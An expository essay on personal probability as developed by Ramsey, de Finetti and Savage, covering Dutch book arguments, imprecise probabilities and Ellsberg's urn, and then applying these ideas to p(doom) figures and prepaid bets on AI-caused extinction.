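# Personal probability in Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, and its use in AI risk estimates

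## Ramsey: measuring belief by willingness to act

Personal probability, or subjective probability, is the view that a probability is one person's degree of belief in a proposition, and that the person's choices reveal how strong the belief is. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey developed this view in *Truth and Probability* (1926), an essay published in 1931, a year after his death at 26. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory and gave a full account of it in 1937. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory the form that economists still use for choice under uncertainty. Writers on artificial intelligence use it when they state a p(doom), which is a person's probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions and time frames vary among writers.

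Suppose somebody puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so it is not obvious what the number measures. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford then asks what a sensible estimate would look like. The answer depends on what a probability is, and Ramsey had three accounts to choose from.

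### Frequency, logic and belief

On the frequency account, a probability is a proportion. If the probability of recovery from smallpox is three-quarters, then three-quarters of smallpox patients recover. Ramsey took this example from ordinary speech and granted, for the sake of argument, that physicists use "probability" in the same way. There are no past AI catastrophes to count. We could count cases in a wider class, such as introductions of powerful new technologies, but any single event belongs to many classes, the choice among them is partly arbitrary, and, as Ramsey pointed out, the frequency can vary greatly with the choice.

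John Maynard Keynes gave a second account in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He held that a probability is a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion. The evidence supports the conclusion to some degree, whatever anyone thinks, much as the premises of a valid argument entail its conclusion. The 20% would then be a claim about how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion that a catastrophe will happen, and two people who drew different numbers from the same evidence could not both be right. Keynes also thought that many of these relations have no numerical value.

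On the third account, which is Ramsey's own, the 20% describes the speaker. It is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Betting odds can be expressed on the same scale. At odds of 4 to 1 against an event, a bettor who stakes £1 receives £5 if the event happens, which is £4 in winnings plus the returned stake. The price of the bet is therefore 0.2 of the payout. If the bettor would as readily sell the bet at that price as buy it, 0.2 is that person's betting quotient for the event.

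Ramsey began his case against Keynes by saying that he did not perceive the probability relations Keynes described. He suspected that nobody else did either, because people agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions. If probability were a matter of logic, it ought to be easiest to see in the simplest cases, yet no one claims to know how probable "this is red" makes "that is blue". People do agree that a tossed coin has a probability of one-half of landing heads, but none of them can say exactly what evidence that probability is relative to. On Keynes's account, people would know the general laws for adding and multiplying probabilities but hardly any particular probability. Ramsey compared this to everyone knowing the laws of geometry while no one could tell whether a given object was round or square.

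The philosopher Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, observes that the argument is psychological. A defender of Keynes could reply that human logical insight is imperfect, but a relation that no one can perceive cannot guide anyone's beliefs. Keynes himself wrote that probability must be relative to human powers, and Ramsey thought this admission was incompatible with the rest of Keynes's theory.

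Keynes answered in 1933, in a biographical essay on Ramsey: "So far I yield to Ramsey – I think he is right." Historians dispute how much he conceded, and *Ramsey and Keynes revisited* (Gerrard, 2023) sets out their readings. Bradley Bateman thinks Keynes came to accept that probabilities are subjective degrees of belief. Rod O'Donnell thinks Keynes conceded only that Ramsey's results follow from Ramsey's axioms. Jochen Runde's reading is in between. He thinks Keynes gave up the logical relations but still thought that some probabilities have no number.

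### Belief as a basis of action

If a probability is a degree of belief, there must be a way to measure that degree. Ramsey proposed that it is, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on the belief. He rejected measuring it by the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people often have almost no feeling about the things they believe most firmly and take for granted. The action may be hypothetical. A person who rarely thinks about the shape of the earth still has a belief about it that would guide them on a long voyage, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it. Ramsey also appealed to physics, where scientists measured electric currents by their effects on a magnetic needle long before they knew what a current was.

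Suppes thinks Ramsey dismissed feelings as a measure of belief too quickly. In 1921 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a theory of how to measure the intensity of sensations, which Ramsey seems not to have known about. Suppes adds that a belief known only through its effects remains an unknown cause, which is unsatisfactory for a science. Both objections are fair, but they don't affect Ramsey's second argument. He wrote that even if introspection could measure conviction, the belief that matters for probability is belief as a basis of action.

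In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he had put off studying the subject partly because he feared where it would lead. He wondered whether, if he came to think there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. Ramsey's account ties belief to action more closely than a moral duty would, because it measures belief by willingness to act. On that account, someone who announced a 30% chance, cared about the outcome and had an easy, effective remedy available, but still would not use it, does not have a credence of 0.3.

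To measure a person's credence from their actions, one must also know how much they value the possible outcomes. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and it replaces money in the calculation. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Ramsey remarked that whenever we go to the station we are betting that a train will run. In an invented example, a traveller assigns a utility of 10 to catching the train, −5 to a wasted trip and 4 to staying at home. With a credence of 0.9 that the train will run, going has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, so the traveller goes. With a credence of 0.5, going has an expected utility of only 2.5, so the traveller stays at home. Going has the higher expected utility only when the credence is above 0.6.

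Ramsey's own worked example runs the calculation backwards, from the choice to the belief. A traveller at a crossroads thinks that one of two roads is probably the right one and takes it. Someone is standing far off across the fields who could settle the matter. How far out of the way would the traveller go to ask? The surer they are of the road, the shorter the detour they will accept. Let *r* be the value of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of arriving at the wrong one, and *f(d)* the cost of the longest detour, *d*, that the traveller would just be willing to make. Walking on without asking has an expected value of *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*, where *p* is the credence that this is the right road. Asking always leads to the right place and is worth *r* − *f(d)*. At the longest acceptable detour the two are equal, which gives

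*p* = 1 − *f(d)*/(*r* − *w*).

If the right road is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and the longest detour worth making to ask the way reduces the value by 3, the traveller's credence that he is on the right road is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Walking on is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, the same as asking, which is worth 10 − 3 = 7. A traveller who would accept a reduction of at most 1 has a credence of 0.9.

The example takes the values of 10, 0 and 3 as known. Money bets put numbers on the stakes, and Ramsey thought the betting method "fundamentally sound" but inexact. An extra pound means less to a person the more pounds they have. Someone quite sure that a coin is fair may therefore refuse to pay £5,000 for a ticket worth £10,000 on heads, because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please. An observer who inferred the person's credence from the price they would pay would set it too low. Some people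 also enjoy betting and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may itself change what the person thinks. Small stakes reduce the distortion from the changing value of money, but people cannot be bothered with trifles.

### Ramsey's scale of value and belief

A person's choices depend on both their beliefs and their values, but an observer sees only the choices, so Ramsey needed a way to separate beliefs from values. He started from a rough psychological theory that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He knew that psychologists had discarded this theory, but defended it as a useful approximation, like Newtonian mechanics. He then imagined offering a person choices between whole courses of events, which he called worlds and labelled with Greek letters.

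Ramsey first needed a proposition *p* whose truth or falsity does not in itself matter to the person. He called such a proposition ethically neutral, though ethics has nothing to do with it. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, uses an example to show why the requirement matters. Someone is offered a puppy if *p* is true and a kitten if it is false, where *p* is the proposition that puppies spread disease and kittens do not. If *p* is true, the puppy is less desirable. The person's choice therefore reflects both this effect and how likely they think *p* is, and an observer cannot separate the two. For most people, a proposition about how a coin lands is a better candidate.

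Ramsey used a neutral proposition, *p*, to define a credence of one-half without knowing how much a person values any outcome. Suppose the person prefers world α to world β and must choose between "α if *p* is true, β if it is false" and "β if *p* is true, α if it is false". Someone who thinks *p* more likely than not will choose the first option, and someone who thinks it less likely will choose the second. Someone who is indifferent between the two must therefore believe *p* to degree 1/2.

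That coin-like proposition can then be used to measure value. Suppose the person is indifferent between "α if *p*, δ if not" and "β if *p*, γ if not". Each world has a weight of one-half, so the weights cancel and α + δ = β + γ, or α − β = γ − δ. The step from α to β is as large as the step from γ to δ. Repeated comparisons build up a scale. Call one world 0 and a better one 100. A world that the person finds exactly as good as an even chance of either gets 50, and a world halfway in value between that world and the better one gets 75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* compare the result to temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because the zero is arbitrary and only differences are meaningful, so a world at 100 is not "twice as good" as one at 50.

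Now the scale can measure belief in any proposition *p*, neutral or not. Find a world α that the person would accept for certain in exchange for the gamble "β if *p* is true, γ if *p* is false". Their credence in *p* is

(α − γ)/(β − γ).

If β has a value of 90, γ has a value of 40, and the person is indifferent between the gamble and a sure world worth 50, then their credence is (50 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.2. Changing the scale doesn't affect the result. For example, doubling every value and adding 10 gives (110 − 90)/(190 − 90), which is also 0.2.

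In this last step, *p* must be true in world β and false in world γ, and the answer must be the same whichever suitable worlds the observer picks. Ramsey stated in a footnote that this requires, for any value on the scale, a world with that value in which *p* is true and another in which *p* is false. The assumption is harmless for a horse race, since a person's life can go well or badly whichever horse wins. It is harder to defend for extinction, because the worlds in which extinction happens may all lie at the bottom of the scale.

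Ramsey listed eight axioms for the scale of value but did not prove that they suffice. Suppes judges them essentially correct. Critics have objected more to the set-up than to the mathematics. One objection is that nobody can take in a whole world in all its detail. Ramsey also supposed that the subject has been convinced that the experimenter has the power of the Almighty, and Richard Jeffrey objected that this would overturn the beliefs being measured. To avoid this problem, Richard Bradley proposes asking the subject to choose as if the options were available.

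Jordan Howard Sobel doubted that anyone has ethically neutral propositions. He did not care whether Dan Quayle had an even number of hairs on his head, but he would care in a world where he had bet on it. Elliott thinks Ramsey's definition avoids this objection because it compares two worlds that differ only in that proposition, so any payout is the same in both. But this reply depends on logical atomism, the theory that every world consists of elementary facts that can vary one at a time, and few philosophers now hold it. Elliott's own solution is a set of theorems that recover Ramsey's kind of measurement without neutral propositions, so the difficulty seems to lie more in Ramsey's method than in the measurement he wanted.

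Ramsey did not claim much precision for any of this. He compared a degree of belief to a time interval, which Einstein had shown has no exact meaning until someone specifies how to measure it. He said that developing the logic in detail would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". He later gave up the psychological reading of the measurement. In a short note of 1929, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated subjective probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

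### Consistency and truth

Ramsey derived the laws of probability from his definitions and concluded that they are laws of consistency, an extension of formal logic to partial belief. He noted in passing that someone who breaks them could face a set of bets that loses whatever happens. In formal logic, people who accept certain premises must also accept what follows from them, but logic doesn't determine which premises they should start with. In the same way, a person with a credence of 0.2 in an AI catastrophe by 2050 must have a credence of 0.8 that there will be none. If they think it could come about in just two ways, and never both at once, their credences in the two must add up to 0.2. But starting with 0.02 or 0.7 would be just as consistent, provided the other credences were adjusted to match. Ramsey openly accepted that a man about to draw a ball from an urn may begin with any expectation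 about its colour, so long as his other expectations fit.

Ramsey thought that being reasonable takes more than consistency, because people also want their beliefs to agree with the facts. He therefore proposed a second branch of the subject, the logic of truth, which assesses habits of forming opinions. A habit here is any rule by which a mind passes from one thought to another. Suppose someone sees a yellow toadstool and infers that it is unwholesome. If they always reason this way, the best credence for them is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome, which is 0.8 if 80 in every 100 are. A habit, unlike a single opinion, can lead to truth in some proportion of cases, and it is better the closer the confidence it produces is to that proportion.

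Forecasters now call this match calibration. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 20% probability, about one in five of them happens. Frequency failed as an account of what the 20% means, but here it serves as a test of the habits behind the estimate. Ramsey took the idea largely from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and called it a kind of pragmatism. Suppes regrets that Ramsey did not say more about how such habits form.

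In notes from 1928, Ramsey saw that the test is hard to apply where cases are few. If people very rarely play a card game, the combination in question may hardly ever have come up, so the proportion of actual cases is no guide. It is also not always clear which cases to count. He imagined a red-haired man of 60. The death rate for men of that age suggests one expectation, but all twenty red-haired men of 60 he had known lived to 70. He knew of no principle for weighing the two against each other. He wrote that he could only put the evidence before his mind and let it act.

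## De Finetti and Savage: why beliefs should obey the laws of probability

De Finetti (1937) based his main argument in *La prévision* on the sure loss that Ramsey had mentioned only in passing. Philosophers use the term Dutch book for a set of bets that a person would accept individually at their own prices, but that together lose money whatever happens. De Finetti called credences coherent if they allow no Dutch book, and credences are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability. Savage later derived the same laws from rules about preference, without using a Dutch book argument.

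### The Dutch book argument

The argument starts by equating a person's credence with their betting quotient. De Finetti assumed that everyone has such a quotient for every bet, a price at which they would take either side. He also assumed that someone who finds each of several bets acceptable will find the whole set acceptable.

Suppose horses A and B are in the same race and cannot both win. A person prices a ticket that pays £1 if A wins at £0.20, one on B at £0.30, and one on "A or B" at £0.60. A bookmaker sells them the "A or B" ticket and buys the other two from them. The person pays £0.60 and receives £0.50, a loss of £0.10 before the race. If either horse wins, they collect £1 on the "A or B" ticket and pay out £1 on the ticket they sold on that horse. If neither wins, nobody pays anything. The person therefore loses £0.10 whatever happens. If they had priced "A or B" at £0.40, the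 bookmaker could have bought that ticket, sold them the other two and made the same profit. The person avoids a sure loss only by pricing "A or B" at £0.50, the sum of the two separate prices.

The other basic laws have simpler proofs. A certainty must have a credence of 1, because someone who prices it at 0.90 will sell for £0.90 a ticket that is bound to cost them £1. No credence can be below 0, because someone with a negative price would pay another person to take a ticket that might win money and cannot lose any. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the bookmaker need not be cunning, since a fool or a well-meaning friend could propose the same bets by accident. The bookmaker needs only the bettor's prices and no knowledge of horses, because the bettor loses whichever horse wins. Someone who knew that A would win could also take the bettor's money, but only because of how the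 race would turn out.

The argument so far is incomplete, because sure losses would be no reason to be coherent if coherent people were open to them too. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently filled this gap by proving the converse theorem, that no Dutch book exists against a person whose prices obey the laws of probability. When prices are probabilities, every ticket costs its expected payout, so every finite set of bets has an expected gain of zero. A set that lost in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no such set exists.

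The word "finite" matters in a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every number seems equally likely. Each number must get a credence of 0, because any larger credence, given to enough numbers, would add up to more than 1. Someone with these credences would sell a ticket on every number for nothing and then pay £1 whichever number came up. De Finetti and Savage still refused to ban such credences. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have since defended people who are open only to infinite Dutch books. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and will expel Eve from the Garden if she eats infinitely many of them. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does about the others, but if she eats them all, she is expelled.

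### Conditional bets and learning

De Finetti also used bets to define conditional credences. A bet on A given rain pays £1 if it rains and A wins, pays nothing if it rains and A loses, and returns the price if it doesn't rain. The price a person puts on this bet is their credence that A will win given rain. To avoid a Dutch book, that price must equal their credence that it will rain and A will win, divided by their credence that it will rain. If those credences are 0.15 and 0.50, the price must be £0.30. Horse A likes wet ground, so the person's credence that it will win is higher given rain (0.30) than before anyone knows the weather (0.20).

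Under Bayes' rule for updating, if the person learns that it has rained, and nothing else, they should move their credence in A to 0.30, the credence they already had in A given rain. This is a further demand, because the price of a conditional bet reflects only what someone thinks today. David Lewis devised an argument for it using bets placed at two different times. Suppose the bettor has the credences above but plans to keep the price of A at £0.20 even if it rains. The day before, the bookmaker sells them the conditional bet for £0.30 and, for another £0.05, a side bet that pays £0.10 if it rains. If the day is dry, the conditional bet is off and the bettor has lost £0.05. If it rains, they gain £0.05 on the side bet, but the bookmaker buys back the ticket on A at the bettor's new price of £0.20, which is £0.10 less than they paid, so they again lose £0.05 overall.

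This argument is weaker than the one about prices at a single time. Bas van Fraassen noticed that the bookmaker has no guaranteed way to profit from someone who has not decided in advance how they will respond to rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* concludes that Lewis's argument counts only against committing in advance to a rule other than Bayes' rule. David Christensen doubts that opinions held at different times need to agree. A husband and wife may rationally disagree, although a bookmaker could guarantee himself a profit by betting with both. Lewis's argument applies to forecasters who announce a method for revising their estimates, but not to those who simply have second thoughts.

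### Objections to the argument

An incoherent person doesn't have to bet. They can turn the bookmaker away or live where there are no bookmakers, and a generous bookmaker could reverse every bet and hand them a certain profit. Hájek compares the possible loss to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which is little reason not to visit. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt, developing a remark of Ramsey's, reply that the bets only illustrate a fault that exists whether or not anyone bets. The "A or B" ticket pays the same as the two separate tickets together, yet the person values it at £0.60 and the pair at £0.50. Armendt calls giving the same thing two different values "divided-mind inconsistency".

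That reply still assumes that the values of bets add up, which is not always true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus home. They might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each but refuse to take both and risk having to walk. This problem arises because money is not utility, and de Finetti's remedy was to keep the stakes small. A more thorough remedy is to pay out the bets in units of utility. But utility is usually defined by deriving it from preferences that obey certain rules, and, as Hájek observes, that derivation already yields probabilities, so the Dutch book argument would be unnecessary.

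Even with payouts in utility, one bet can interfere with another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less likely to win a bet on her mood. Setting such cases aside would not help, because a person might be incoherent only in those cases.

Another objection is that a sure loss shows imprudence rather than an error of belief. Christensen compares the bookmaker to a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone who breaks the laws of probability. Its victims would have a reason to conform, but one unrelated to whether their beliefs were any good. Christensen's own version of the argument therefore concerns which bets a person's beliefs justify as fair. He considers a "simple agent" who values only money, and every extra pound equally. He argues that if this agent's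 credences justify a set of bets that is certain to lose money, the credences are defective, and would be just as defective in anyone else. The reply in the encyclopedia is that the fault lies in the agent's beliefs and preferences together, so the beliefs alone may not be to blame.

To be coherent, a person must also be fully confident in every logical truth, including those that nobody has checked. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might reasonably give it a credence of 0.9, even though a bet against it is certain to lose. Defenders reply that coherence is an ideal that people can approach but not reach. If we accept this, the argument works best against people who use their credences to make choices, because they rely on how their beliefs and preferences combine, and incoherence is a fault in that combination.

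### Lower and upper prices

De Finetti's demand for a single two-way price is the easiest of his assumptions to give up. Shopkeepers buy at one price and sell at a higher one, and a cautious bettor may do the same. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, describes how the British statistician Cedric Smith worked out this idea in 1961. Smith's bettor would bet at 2 to 1 on sun against rain, and at 1 to 4 on rain against sun. This bettor thinks sun is between two and four times as probable as rain, and need not be more exact. If sun and rain are the only possibilities, the bettor will buy a £1 ticket on sun for up to about £0.67, sell one for £0.80 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

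The two limits are called lower and upper probabilities, and the range between them is an imprecise probability. Someone who quotes such ranges can avoid a Dutch book as long as at least one coherent set of single prices fits within them, because they then buy at or below those prices and sell at or above them. If those prices are used as probabilities, no set of bets has a negative expected gain, so none can lose in every case. The Dutch book argument therefore rules out incoherent prices, but it leads to a single probability for an event only if the person has already agreed to quote a single price.

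### Savage's postulates

Savage's theory, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), starts from choices of every kind. A state is one way the world might be, described as fully as the decision requires, and an event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that might happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state. For example, leaving an umbrella at home means getting wet if it rains and not having to carry it if it stays dry. Savage takes a person's preferences among acts as given and works out what follows if they obey seven postulates.

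The ordering postulate requires a person to rank all acts. They must prefer one of any two acts or be indifferent between them, and if they prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, they must prefer the first to the third. Someone whose preferences ran in a circle would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what they started with, minus the fees. This argument does not show that a person must be able to compare every pair of acts. Smith's bettor, who has no settled preference between his two prices, does not meet that requirement.

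Savage's second postulate is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, the preference between them should not depend on what that consequence is. Suppose two holiday bookings give the same refund if there is a strike. Whatever the size of the refund, the choice between them should depend only on what they offer if there is no strike. Savage wrote that, except perhaps for the ordering postulate, he knew of no other principle of decision outside logic "that finds such ready acceptance".

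The third postulate says that preferences between prizes do not depend on the state. A person who prefers £100 to £5 prefers it whether or not it rains, though some events do change what a prize is worth. Savage made an exception for null events, which have a probability of zero in his theory. An event is null if the person does not care which prize they would receive if it occurred. The fourth postulate says that the event a person prefers to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on horse A for a prize of £100 would make the same choice for a prize of £5. The other three postulates require that the person prefers some consequences to others, that they can divide the states as finely as they need, and that their preferences extend sensibly to acts with infinitely many consequences.

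Savage could now define "more probable" by preference. One event is more probable than another for a person if they would rather stake a prize on it. Dividing the possibilities into many small, equally probable events turns this ranking into numbers. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets that the person considers equally likely to win. If they would rather stake the prize on horse A than on a block of 199 tickets, but would rather stake it on 201 tickets than on A, their credence in A winning is between 0.199 and 0.201.

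Savage's representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven postulates always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from a unique set of probabilities and a utility scale on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Savage derived probability and utility together from preferences, so he needed neither Ramsey's ethically neutral proposition nor de Finetti's money. The theorem does not determine which probabilities a person should have or show that anyone actually calculates with them. Savage meant the postulates as a standard for checking his own decisions. Their authority depends on whether people still accept them after seeing what they require.

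### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people violate Savage's axioms. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
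|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People most often preferred I to II and IV to III. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring I to II means that red is more probable than black, but preferring IV to III means that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and removing yellow from both sides leaves black more probable than red. This is true whatever the utility of $100, as long as people prefer it to nothing. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

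Bets I and IV are attractive because their chances of winning are known, at one-third and two-thirds. The chance of winning bet II could be anything from zero to two-thirds, and that of bet III anything from one-third to one. Ellsberg used the term "ambiguity" for this lack of good information about probabilities. He suggested that people compromise between their best estimate of a bet's value and the worst value that seems reasonable. In his example, winning is worth 6 units, and the best estimate gets a weight of one-quarter and the worst case three-quarters. Bet I then scores 2 and bet II 0.5, while bet III scores 2.5 and bet IV 4, which matches the common choices of I over II and IV over III. Zappia reports that Ellsberg, in his doctoral thesis, used Smith's lower and upper prices to argue that such choices do not expose anyone to a Dutch book.

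Ellsberg admitted that he had gathered his answers under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", largely from colleagues, but later experiments confirmed the pattern. He thought it more important that many people kept to their choices after studying how those choices conflicted with the postulates. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard statistician who defended Savage, found that subjects followed the postulates when he presented the problem differently, and concluded that people need training in handling uncertainty. Ellsberg objected that Raiffa's presentation left out significant information.

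According to Ellsberg, Savage himself was among those who violated the sure-thing principle and stood by their choices. Ellsberg added, "I have been reluctant to try him again". Savage had also chosen against his own postulates in an earlier puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais, but that time he reconsidered, called his choice an error and reversed it. Zappia found no sign in Savage's papers that he ever denied Ellsberg's report, but the correspondence is incomplete, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence that he agreed.

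Savage's letters show that he was unpersuaded but uneasy. In 1962 he told de Finetti that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say. In 1963 he wrote to the economist William Fellner, another critic, that his own assumptions were unsatisfactory in certain ways but still "almost the best I know how to propose", and that he hoped he would recognise a better system if one came along. In 1989, eighteen years after Savage's death, David Schmeidler published an axiomatic theory that allows for Ellsberg's choices.

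Savage was also unsure about imprecise probabilities. He complained that lower and upper probabilities "at least double the vagueness that they intended to alleviate", since a person has to fix two numbers instead of one. But he also told de Finetti that he could assign probabilities to some serious events, such as total war in the near future, only with ample uncertainty. The two of them had repeatedly claimed in a joint paper that people who do not act on some definite set of probabilities expose themselves to needless loss. When Savage returned to this claim in 1964, he thought it "somewhat exaggerated", though he hoped he was wrong.

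## Betting odds in AI risk writing, and what a bet on extinction can reveal

### How betting odds reached AI risk writing

The betting view of probability came to AI risk writing mostly second-hand, through the overlapping communities of rationalists, who try to improve how people reason, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains how people in these communities arrive at a credence. They imagine a ticket worth $100 if a forecast comes true and nothing if it does not, then ask themselves the most they would pay for it and the least they would sell it for. Karnofsky would not pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, and would not sell one for $20. His credence is therefore between 20% and 80%, and he thinks 50% is a reasonable single figure.

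These are de Finetti's prices, with the gap that Cedric Smith allowed between the buying price and the selling price. Karnofsky doesn't name de Finetti, Smith, Ramsey or Savage. For the theory, he refers readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Karnofsky quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky argues that many separate theorems lead to the same result, that people whose choices do not fit some set of probabilities and utilities are working against their own goals.

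Karnofsky thinks the theory is solid but the everyday practice has little track record. He also describes "modesty probabilities": some people feel that an outcome is almost impossible but give it 1% or 10% because they don't know how to be confident in a lower number. Someone who says 10% for this reason might refuse to pay even $5 for the ticket that pays $100 if the outcome happens, in which case 10% is not their betting quotient.

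In a note to *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that market betting odds could illustrate what he meant by a best subjective estimate, but added that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", since a winner could not collect. Even so, Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith multiplied his credences in six premises to reach about 5% by 2070, and later raised the figure to more than 10%.

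People in these communities also apply the theory to changes of mind. A reader of Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* worked out how much a coherent person can expect their credence to go up and down. Their credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. A person at 20% can therefore have at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30% by their own estimate, because two-thirds of 30% is already 20%. From 30%, the chance of falling back to 20% is at most seven-eighths, and it is that high only if they would otherwise become certain. The chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times is then at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about half a percent.

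These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios noted that people inside a lab can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane. On de Finetti's account, offering a speaker a bet is the way to find out whether they mean the number as a credence.

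### Bets on the end of the world

People who bet that the world will end cannot collect their winnings afterwards, so they have to be paid first. In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed a contract between someone who thinks gold will become worthless in 2020 and someone who thinks it will in 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year until 2020, then receives two ounces a year until 2030. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in these contracts would show when people expected an apocalypse. The economist Robin Hanson objected that such a market would only reproduce interest rates, which already give the price of having something now instead of later.

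The economist Garett Jones revived the idea on Econlib (2012) under the name "uninsurance policy". The pessimist receives the premium at once and pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones suggested that the pessimist repay $2 for each dollar after a dozen years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. A reader commenting on *Betting on Bad Futures*, a summary of the scheme, argued that someone who believes the world is about to end will spend all their money first and have nothing left to repay if they are wrong, so a lender might want the extra. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky conceded Hanson's point about interest rates and wrote that he should have just said "Oops".

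Yudkowsky nevertheless made a prepaid bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who sent him $100 in January 2017. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth, or if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world.

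The bet looks like a test of two opposed credences, but Caplan's has no effect on whether he should accept. Suppose he means to save the $100 until 2030 in any case, and let *q* be his credence that he will be around to use the money. If Yudkowsky is sure to pay, the bet has an expected value of 200*q*. Investing the $100 for 13 years at a real interest rate of *r*, meaning a rate after inflation, has an expected value of 100(1 + *r*)¹³*q*. The bet is better when

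200*q* > 100(1 + *r*)¹³*q*.

The *q* cancels, leaving (1 + *r*)¹³ < 2, which is true when *r* is below about 5.5% a year. Caplan describes the wager as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. He considers AI doom fanciful, but somebody who thought it 60% likely would have had the same reason to accept.

Yudkowsky keeps the $100 whatever happens and repays $200 only if the world survives. If a dollar in 2030 is worth as much to him as a dollar in 2017, he gains on average when 100 > 200(1 − *p*), where *p* is his credence in doom, so his break-even credence is 50%. If he discounts future money by 2% a year, the $200 is worth about $155 in 2017, and the break-even credence falls to 1 − 100/155, or about 35%. An observer who knew his discount rate, and that he had no other way of getting money early, could infer a minimum for his credence.

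In practice he may be able to borrow. If he borrowed $100 at a real rate of 2%, he would owe $129 in 2030, compared with $200 for the bet. He repays neither if the world ends, and the loan is $71 cheaper if it survives, so the loan is better at any credence in extinction below 1. At a real rate of 6% he would owe $213, so the bet would be better at any credence below 1. The break-even rate is 5.5%, as it was for Caplan. Once both of them can use ordinary credit markets, their credences don't affect whether the bet is worth taking, and Hanson's objection fully applies.

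The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* recommends that people who expect the world to end soon take out a mortgage that defers as much of the repayment as possible. It also notes that money would be as useless in a utopia of abundance as after an apocalypse. A person who borrows heavily because they expect never to miss the money could therefore be very optimistic about AI.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 2030. That would be a real return of at least about 19% a year over less than four years. Without discounting, Colbourn's break-even credence is still 50%, but anyone able to borrow at a real rate below 19% would do better with a loan. Caplan adds that people who took such a view seriously would obviously borrow massively to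 enjoy their final years, but that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be doing so.

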